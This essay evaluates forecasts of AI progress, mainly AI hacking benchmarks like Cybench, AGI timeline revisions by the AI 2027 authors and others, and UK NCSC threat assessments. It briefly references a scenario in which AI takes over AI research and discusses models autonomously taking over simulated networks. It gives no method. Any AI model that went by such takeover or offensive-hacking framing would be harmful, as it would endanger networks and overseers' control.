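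### Forecasts before and after o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model after 138 people had answered the survey and before another 275 did. The effect was largest on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% in a day. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because the early forecasts that were too low offset the larger number of later forecasts that were too high.

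If the survey had closed before the announcement, the FrontierMath forecast would have been further off than the Cybench forecast. People who responded after the announcement had seen a large surprise and adjusted their forecasts too far.

The announcement was less useful for forecasting Cybench because OpenAI gave no Cybench score for o3, and nobody had published one by May 2025. Respondents could only infer that a model so much better at mathematics and programming would also be better at hacking.

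### An outdated starting score

The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was too low. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1.

The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding 27 points to the correct starting score gives a forecast of 72%, so the outdated score may explain half of the 20-point miss. The other half would come from underestimating progress during 2025, which was 37 points. This assumes that respondents thought in terms of gains from the current score, and that the tests of o1 and Opus 4.5 were comparable.

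The survey's revenue question had the same problem. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the respondents' expected growth rate to that value gives a forecast of $21.8 billion, which reduces the error by about 40%.

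Published figures are always somewhat out of date, so when a quantity is growing fast, the latest published value understates the current one and lowers forecasts that start from it. Unlike a surprise model release, this error is predictable, and forecasters can correct it by checking the date of the starting value. Forecasts can still be too high despite this error. Respondents overestimated the SWE-Bench Verified result even though its starting score was also out of date for much of the survey.

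### Did respondents ignore the trend?

Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and suggested that the Cybench forecasts missed partly because many people reasoned from how hard the benchmark looked rather than extending the existing trend.

A benchmark score cannot rise above 100%, so analysts often extend it with a logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle and flattens towards the top. For a score $s$, the curve assumes that the log odds

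$$\ell = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

rise by the same amount each year. The median forecast, from 35% to 62%, implies a rise of 1.1. The actual rise, from o1's 45% to 82%, was 1.7.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, fitted a logistic curve to Cybench scores and predicted a rise from 40% in December 2024 to 80% in December 2025, or 1.8 in log odds. That is very close to the actual pace, which supports Epoch AI's explanation. But Dean published the forecast in April 2025, almost three months after the survey closed and after several stronger models had come out. Cybench had existed only since August 2024, so survey respondents had at most a few months of scores to extrapolate from.

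The Manifold market allows a comparison closer in time, although it closed early, in February 2025, because Manifold was shutting down that type of market. When it closed, its prices put the median between 75% and 85%, a range that contained the eventual result. However, the market was so small that one or two confident traders could have set the prices. Nine forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* gave an even closer estimate of 82.6%, but they may have made it after the score was known.

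### Did they expect companies to hide their scores?

Epoch AI's other explanation is that many respondents expected AI companies not to publish high Cybench scores. A high score could make a model look dangerous and attract scrutiny.

A respondent who reasoned this way may have predicted capability correctly but misjudged publicity. That mistake would make the forecast too low without affecting a forecast of what models can do.

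The expectation had some basis, because OpenAI reported results on its own set of hacking tasks, where o1 scored 23%, o3 58% and its Deep Research agent 70%. But the question asked for the best score from any developer, so it was enough that Anthropic was willing to publish.

The same reasoning should have lowered the forecasts for OpenAI's danger ratings, since OpenAI has even more control over those ratings than over benchmark results. Yet the median respondent thought OpenAI would probably raise its ratings for both hacking and autonomy. Fear of secrecy can therefore be only part of the explanation.

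### OpenAI's cyber risk rating

Under its original safety framework, OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk of its models as low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise from low to medium by the end of 2025. Within months, OpenAI rated Deep Research medium. Eight forecasters in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which used the same questions, gave the increase an 85% chance.

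The Metaculus forecasters were closer to the outcome, but a single event cannot show whether their median forecast of 60% was too low. If forecasters are perfectly calibrated, six in ten of the events they give a 60% chance will happen on average. If the real chance was 90%, this event was only 1.5 times as likely as the median respondent thought. If 60% were the right probability for each of several independent events, the chance of all of them happening would fall below 5% only with six or more events.

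Two other ratings in the survey had a definite outcome, and both rose. Respondents had given a 65% chance to a rise in the rating for autonomy and a 30% chance to a rise in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Better general models raise several ratings at once, so the three events were not independent. If they had been, the median forecasts would imply a 12% chance that all three would happen.

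The biological result also required a judgement call. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved, but the organisers eventually counted it as a yes.

### The hacking forecasts in AI 2027

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It predicts Cybench scores and a "hacking horizon" for the leading US company's best internal model. The hacking horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a top team of five professionals would take, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate at no greater cost than the team.

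| Date | Cybench | Hacking horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | – |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 1.0 month |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 0.4 months |

Dean derived the horizon from Cybench. Its hardest task took the fastest human team about 25 hours, so a model that solves everything on the benchmark can handle contest problems of that length. Real hacking is harder because nobody guarantees that a solution exists. Dean assumed that a team would have to try about five approaches to find one that works, and so divided the 25 hours by five.

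The Cybench forecast for December 2025 was two points below the result. It was probably a little too low by its own criteria, which allowed ten attempts and included unreleased models. The forecast for December 2026 was 100%, which Claude Mythos Preview reached about eight months early. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, noted that it was the first model to complete every task. After that, the benchmark could not measure any further progress.

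Even this record depends on which tasks Anthropic ran. *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives scores on a smaller set of 35 tasks. On that set, Opus 4.5 scored 89%, rather than the 82% it scored on the larger set, and Opus 4.6 reached 100% before Mythos Preview.

The hacking horizon forecast is harder to score because nobody has timed teams of five on a representative set of hacking tasks. Dean multiplied team time by five to get individual working time, which puts the forecast for February 2026 at about 5.6 hours of one expert's work. That is between Lyptus's results for the best models of that month, 3.2 hours with the normal token budget and 10.5 hours with a larger one.

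Dean's forecast of five hours for December 2026 corresponds to 25 hours of one expert's work. In the spring, Mythos Preview finished AISI's 20-hour range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI, by July Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, a task AISI estimated would take experts several working days. Models may therefore have reached the December forecast around mid-year. But these results cover only a few tasks, with no one defending the network, so the forecast could also have been about right.

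Dean separately forecast that the leading Chinese company would score 90% on Cybench by December 2026. Epoch AI reported in July that AISI and Irregular placed the Chinese model GLM 5.2 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on hacking. That would correspond to a Cybench score between 82% and 100%, so this forecast does not look too high either.

The pace that Dean predicted for 2025 and 2026 is close to AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. Dean published the forecast in April 2025, seven months before AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI revised its estimate of the pace upward in early 2026, but a forecast at the faster pace was already available.

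The forecast of much faster growth for 2027 is based on a different argument. Dean extended the horizon beyond the end of Cybench by assuming that hacking ability would grow with AI's contribution to AI research. The accuracy of the earlier forecasts is only weak evidence about whether that assumption is right.

### Other dated forecasts

Forecasts of what attackers will do have a different record from forecasts of test scores. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked in *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) whether a state would use AI in a cyberattack that significantly disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. No such attack happened. The final crowd forecast, from 67 forecasters, was 4%. This was a good forecast, but it was easy to make because it dates from just before the deadline.

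The State of AI Report made one prediction that was clearly too high. It predicted in 2025 that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would lead to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The UN Security Council did discuss AI risks, but no attack was shown to have triggered an emergency debate. The report graded its prediction as partly correct, though a strict reading of the wording would make it a miss.

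Some forecasts of test scores were also too high, though not on Cybench. Metaculus forecasters answering AI Digest's questions predicted 65.7% on FrontierMath (the result was 40.7%) and 1.25 on RE-Bench (the result was 1.13). They correctly predicted the direction of OpenAI's cyber rating but were too optimistic elsewhere, so their record again looks mixed.

The clearest sign of underestimation outside Cybench comes from a forecast that has not yet resolved. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, between July 2025 and January 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop exceptionally powerful exploits in three months of full-time work. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters.

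Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Mythos Preview. They do not think AI has met their threshold, since no version without strong safeguards is publicly available, but they could not rule out that such a version would meet it. Their survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each wave, and they changed their view because of one model. The forecast may prove to be a large underestimate, but it cannot be scored yet.

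AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, asking about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and the help AI gives its users. The survey closed on 25 January. Cybench would have been a poor choice for a second year because models reached the maximum score within months.

One of the new questions is about METR's doubling time for software tasks and will be resolved with METR's data as of 31 December 2026. Manifold has a market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, where prices imply a median between 3.5 and 4 months. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months falls in that range, but traders who bought after it was published will have known about it.

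### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

People are bad at extending exponential growth in their heads. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people the first few values of a growing series and asked them to estimate a later one. A series that starts 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 will reach about 22,000 five steps later if it keeps growing at the same rate. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

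*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found related errors in surveys of American households. Respondents estimated the interest rate on a loan repaid in monthly instalments, and nearly all guessed too low. For example, someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year pays $200 in interest. That looks like a rate of 20%, but the annual rate is about 35%. Part of this error may come from forgetting that the borrower owes less each month. Still, households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less.

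These results do not explain the Cybench miss well. A score capped at 100% does not grow exponentially, and anyone who extended it as an exponential would soon predict an impossible score.

AI Digest's revenue question is a better test because revenue can keep multiplying. Respondents saw figures showing that the three companies' annualised revenue had risen from about $1.7 billion to $4.7 billion. Adding the same amount again gives $7.7 billion, while multiplying by the same factor gives $13 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was higher than both. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year, so they understood that growth compounds but underestimated the rate.

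Forecasts of time horizons look more like the laboratory results. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

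The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of 216 days, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. Using METR's January estimate of 131 days, for models since 2023, would have given a forecast of about 5.8 hours. The experts' forecast was only slightly higher than the public's, and both were well below the recent trend, though the forecasters may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

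By November, the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours. The median forecasts would be too low by at least a factor of two.

The same institute's forecasts of cybercrime losses are even closer to a straight line. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's predictions of losses in two scenarios, which the table compares with simple extensions of the rise since 2022.

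| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Same yearly increase | Same yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $25 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $32 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $42 billion | $87 billion |

In the slow scenario, the forecasts are close to the straight-line projection. Even assuming rapid AI progress, experts predicted less for 2031 than the recent growth rate would imply. The lower forecasts may be reasonable, because few quantities keep doubling indefinitely and cybercrime depends on much more than AI. The outcomes of these forecasts are not yet known.

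Knowing a subject does not seem to protect forecasters much from the error that Wagenaar and Sagaria described. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts with superforecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them equally accurate overall. Calculation helps more. Dean, for example, used a fitted curve to calculate that the hacking horizon grew five- to sixfold a year. People who extend a fitted trend with a calculator will not make the error, though they may still make it when they judge by intuition whether the answer is plausible.

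## Forecasters who changed their predictions over time

The most direct way to look for biased revisions is to follow people who forecast the same event several times. Hardly anyone has done this for AI's hacking ability. The best series of forecasts are about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about cyber forecasts. However, both kinds of forecaster watch the same models, and many rely on the same METR data.

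### The authors of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, regularly publish their median dates for AI milestones, meaning the dates by which they think each milestone is 50% likely to have been reached. The table shows their medians for AI that can take over programming at a leading AI company.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
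|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 or earlier | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | by end of 2027 |
| Lifland | 2030 | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | by end of 2027 |

The 2026 medians up to August come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo's first entry is an inference from his 2028 median for human-level AI in general. The November entries are also inferences, based on the idea that an AI that can replace researchers should be able to replace programmers too. By then the group was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027.

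Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By April 2026, Lifland's median was back where it had been a year earlier. The target had become slightly easier, since the "automated coder" of 2026 was a somewhat weaker system than the "superhuman coder" of 2025, so Lifland had if anything become a little more cautious.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that in 2025 Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the AI 2027 forecasts, moved his predicted date later. FutureSearch itself had given the latest date of all, 2032, and moved it up to 2031 in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, lowered his probability of full automation of AI research before 2028 in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He later raised his probability of the same milestone by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in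 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The podcaster Wiblin (2026) described a broader trend in which short forecasts became more common after the first reasoning models, and predicted dates moved later again in the second half of 2025.

Forecasters of AI progress don't always revise upward. None of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic predicted earlier dates in January 2026 than they had in April 2025.

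Some of these revisions had little to do with AI progress. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast later, partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model. The April 2026 move to earlier dates came partly from METR's new task suite, on which recent growth looked faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, the group specified that its dates assume only technical limits will slow development, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for other slowdowns, such as government intervention,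 but the forecasters had given these little thought and some had already assumed there would be none. It is therefore unclear whether the new wording moved any dates.

The AI 2027 scenario overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

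### Testing Lifland's forecasts

Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are the best series for testing whether forecasts are systematically revised upward. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All but the last median come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A median given only as a year counts as the middle of that year, and a positive revision means an earlier date.

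| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Revision in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | – |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 10 |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 12 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 3 |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 1 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | −2 |
| November 2025 | 2035 | −2 |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 0.5 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | 1.5 |

The average revision is 3.0 years with a standard error of 1.6. That gives a $t$ statistic of 1.8, just short of the one-sided 5% threshold. Seven of the nine revisions were upward. If both directions were equally likely, seven or more would be upward 9% of the time. One of the seven is only half a year and may be due to rounding.

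Regressing each revision on the one before it gives

$$r_t = 0.19 + 0.61\,r_{t-1}$$

with a standard error of 0.24 on the slope. A move in one direction therefore tended to bring another about 60% as large, as Nordhaus found for economic forecasts. But much of this comes from the two big moves at the start. Without that first pair the slope drops to 0.28, with a standard error of 0.15, and is no longer significant.

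After April 2026, the fitted line predicted that Lifland's next revision would move the forecast about a year earlier, and the direction was right. In their November update, Lifland and the other authors gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which must be a large upward revision for Lifland, whose median had been 2033. Counting it as a tenth revision makes eight out of ten upward, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance falls to 5.5%. However, adding a revision to the data because it was dramatic makes this probability misleadingly low.

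Another problem with the tests is that an unbiased forecaster can make only downward revisions until AGI arrives. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any coming year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Her median date will then slip by a year for every year that passes, and the small chance of an early arrival balances these slips. Lifland's 27-year shift toward an earlier date is therefore stronger evidence against the no-bias hypothesis than the $t$ statistic suggests.

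Using medians is also a problem, because the martingale property holds for averages. In August 2026, Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The average of such a lopsided distribution is much later than its median and can move differently.

Any bias in Lifland's forecasts came early in the series. Lifland's median date had moved earlier by 28 years as of December 2024, then moved later by one year over the next 16 months. In 2021, Lifland had deliberately discounted forecasts with short timelines, reasoning that people drawn to AI safety are inclined to believe them. A year later, Lifland wrote of having "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks. A forecaster who drops one mistaken assumption in stages will make several upward revisions, but those revisions are weak evidence of how the forecasts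 will change once the assumption is gone.

Kokotajlo's series goes back to 2018 and appears to show an even larger change, but most of it rests on shaky numbers. His forecast date for AGI moved 43 years earlier by the end of 2022, and by January 2026 he had pushed it back by about three and a half years. Two revisions, from 2070 to 2050 and then to 2030, account for 40 of the 43 years. AI Futures Project inferred the 2070 and 2050 medians from his probabilities for 2040, and the 2030 date was for a "point of no return" rather than for AGI.

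### Did the forecasters under-react before November?

The November revision followed one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

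The forecasters published a full probability distribution, which gave a surprise this large less than a 1 in 25 chance. Either they were unlucky or their model was too confident. But the size of the surprise depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold, and at the bottom of that range the part due to AI would be only about 1.2-fold. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

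The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought that many people were belatedly making revisions they should have made months earlier. That is a claim of systematic bias, and the group's August update allows a partial check. It included a simple formula for the arrival of an automated coder. If AI currently makes programmers $u$ times as fast, $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, and an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, the number of months left is

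$$d\,\log_2\frac{19}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo used a twofold speed-up and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. His final median of November 2027 came from a fuller model. In April, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up, and their answers implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Those figures give a date a little over nine months after April, in early 2027.

He had information that pointed to an earlier date, but he discounted it for three reasons. Employees of an AI company may overestimate how much AI helps them, colleagues he respected thought the doubling time was longer, and a METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low. The staff survey turned out to be closer to the November forecast, but that is also only a forecast, and he will look right to have discounted the evidence if nobody has built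 an automated coder by 2028.

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but became less comfortable with that position after reflecting. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people were now over-reacting. METR's findings concern how fast AI is automating AI research. They don't show whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every field. Building such AI may require data from outside AI research.

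If forecasters were too slow to react, their dates should keep moving earlier in 2027 even without another surprise. If they overreacted, some of November's revision should reverse.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, the forecasting researcher who did well in AI Digest's survey, predicted in Planned Obsolescence what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. That forecast is now nearly ready to score. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, so reaching 24 hours required a doubling about every five months. The old trend would have given a little under 20 hours, and she added some in case growth had sped up.

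In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours.

The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at METR's latest estimated pace. Cotra knew the estimate was unreliable and also looked at individual tasks. The suite had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably.

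In November, Faisal reported a working week for the best models. If that means 40 hours, the result so far is at Cotra's 80th percentile. Her January median was too low by 0.7 doublings, an ordinary miss, and her March guess is too high by 1.3, so she revised in the right direction but too far. A stronger model could still change this before the end of December, and the November measurement used a newer suite.

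Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 in November would mean one doubling about every five months, slower than the 3.6 months METR found across its data. The likeliest explanation is that the 12-hour estimate was somewhat too high. People tend to revise their forecasts when a result stands out, and such results are more likely than others to be too high by chance.

In January, Cotra had also listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the others. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. By mid-August, AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably produced a passable visual novel, but it had not organised a wedding.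 Cotra also considered her prediction about publishable mathematics "beaten in spirit".

That makes three or four successes. Her probabilities implied five by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if successes arrive evenly through the year, so the count alone is close to what she predicted. Her case for faster progress rests mainly on mathematics, where AI was far ahead of her forecast.

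### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported the 2023 forecast, from 2,778 respondents.

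Both revisions were upward, but the first moved the forecast one year earlier over six years, and the second moved it 13 years earlier in a little over one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the pattern looks more like one large surprise than a steady drift. The surveys can't show how individuals changed their minds, because each one drew a new sample, and the 2023 survey covered more conferences.

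The wording of the question affects the forecast far more than the year of the survey does. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet in 2023 the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for occupations moved more than 20 years later, from the late 2130s to 2164, while the date for tasks moved a year earlier. An analyst could therefore find an upward or a downward revision in the same two surveys, depending on which question they used.

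### Who announces a change of mind

Most forecasters never publish a second forecast, and those who do are not a random sample. Someone who has just concluded that a dangerous technology is a year away has more reason to publish immediately than someone who now thinks it will take longer. Suppose a new model leads 50 people to expect faster progress and another 50 to expect slower progress. If half of the first group write about it but only a fifth of the second do, readers will see 25 upward revisions and 10 downward ones.

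The AI Futures Project avoids some of this problem because it plans to publish every quarter and has reported revisions in both directions. But it released its November update less than three months after the previous one, and said it had hurried because the subject was urgent. The size and direction of the change therefore affected when readers saw it.

Journalists can also choose comparisons that make a forecast seem to have moved later than it did. The AI 2027 authors did push back their dates, as several newspapers reported in January 2026, but some of the articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one. The authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, so the comparison exaggerated the delay.

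Forecasters also tend to announce changes to their predictions at around the same time. Mowshowitz listed new predictions from the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but all of them followed the same METR assessment, so together they count as roughly one observation. Some forecasters also help measure progress. Cotra now works at METR, and Jurkovic contributed to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

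## Official assessments of the AI cyber threat

Government agencies publish forecasts directly about AI and hacking. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has issued three since 2024, all using the same set of probability words. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. The third assessment came out in autumn 2026 and runs to 2028.

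### What the probability words mean

NCSC analysts take their probability words from the PHIA yardstick, a scale named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for UK intelligence analysts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
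| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The ranges have gaps between them. Many readers would not guess that a "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not. A move from "highly likely" to "almost certain" could be a rise of anywhere from five percentage points (90% to 95%) to nearly 20.

The NCSC's scale also has no term stronger than "almost certainly", which already appears in five of the six key judgements from May 2025. Many of its judgements predict only a direction. For example, the NCSC was almost certain that attacks would become more frequent, which would be true whether AI made them 1% more frequent or ten times as frequent. The NCSC could therefore greatly increase its estimate of the effect without changing the wording of that judgement.

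### The same judgements in three assessments

The table's 2026 column relies on the NCSC's annual review, its advice and a speech by its chief executive, Richard Horne, mostly as reported by others. "Raised" means the NCSC gave a higher probability or expected a more serious effect.

| Judgement | January 2024 | May 2025 | Change | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | *likely* to make existing techniques more efficient, with human experts still needed | *almost certain* to help exploit known flaws, *highly likely* to help skilled attackers find new ones | raised | *likely* use against known flaws in old technology, at scale across critical infrastructure | not comparable |
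| Fully automated attacks | "more advanced uses" of AI *unlikely* before 2025 | *unlikely* to 2027 for advanced attacks | not comparable | *highly likely* that states will use AI routinely by 2028 | not comparable |
| Access to advanced tools | sophisticated uses *highly likely* to stay with well-resourced groups, improved tools *almost certain* to spread later | access *highly likely* to widen, but only top states get the full benefit | unchanged | *highly likely* use of AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | not comparable |
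| Time from disclosure to exploitation | already falling, AI *highly likely* to speed this up | down to days, AI *almost certain* to reduce it further | raised | advice to patch within hours | not comparable |
| Volume and impact of attacks | *almost certain* to increase | *highly likely* to increase | lowered | *highly likely* increase in scale and efficiency | unchanged |

The largest revision was to the NCSC's view of where AI would matter most. In January 2024, it expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). It expected only "minimal uplift" in malware and exploits for organised criminals, and saw a realistic possibility of some uplift for the most capable states. In May 2025, the NCSC considered it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws.

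The one lowered judgement is probably an accident of drafting. In the body of its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions, a lower probability than it gave in January 2024. In the key judgements at the top of the same document, it was almost certain that AI would increase their "frequency and intensity". An analyst could record a downward revision or none, depending on which of these sentences they compared with the 2024 judgement.

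Both raised judgements come from one document and may have the same cause, so they amount to little more than one observation.

### Changes in 2026 that may not be revisions

In a June 2026 lecture hosted by the defence think tank RUSI, Horne said attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In May 2025 the NCSC had been almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws. "Likely" is a lower probability than "almost certain", but Horne's forecast requires far more to happen, since one attacker with a slightly better tool would have been enough to fulfil the earlier one.

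The NCSC called AI-powered ransomware "likely" in June and "highly likely" in November, with the same end date for both forecasts. This is not necessarily an upward revision, because the June forecast requires attacks at scale, while a single attack would make the November forecast true.

A rough calculation shows how little the November forecast requires. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about three-quarters of them. That leaves around 50 a year, or 100 in two years, for criminals and everyone else. If each incident independently has a probability $q$ of being a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one is

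$$1 - (1-q)^{100}$$

This is between 80% and 90% when $q$ is between 1.6% and 2.3%. So "highly likely" is consistent with about one in 50 of these incidents being of the predicted kind. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because some of the incidents hit suppliers rather than the infrastructure itself.

Headlines and news coverage make the wording of the NCSC's forecasts harder to track. The agency's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, gives no probability in its headline, which has the UK "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will" in the headline and "likely" in the text. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, gives the correct "highly likely" in the article but "likely" in the title. Someone who compiled the forecasts from headlines could mistake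 an editor's choice of word for a revision.

### What had happened by December 2026

The NCSC's January 2024 judgement that AI would give only limited help with exploits seems to have held for the two years it covered. It became outdated soon afterwards, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. The NCSC had assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and advised readers to keep that assumption under review. The model's release doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the forecast period had already ended, but anyone still relying on the judgement would have been badly wrong.

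The forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks is harder to check. Serious incidents increased at first. The NCSC reported a 50% rise in "highly significant" incidents in its 2025 annual review, as RUSI researcher Jarnecki noted. It classed 204 of the 429 incidents in that review as nationally significant, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That count fell to 80 out of 337 in the year to August 2026, Constantin reported.

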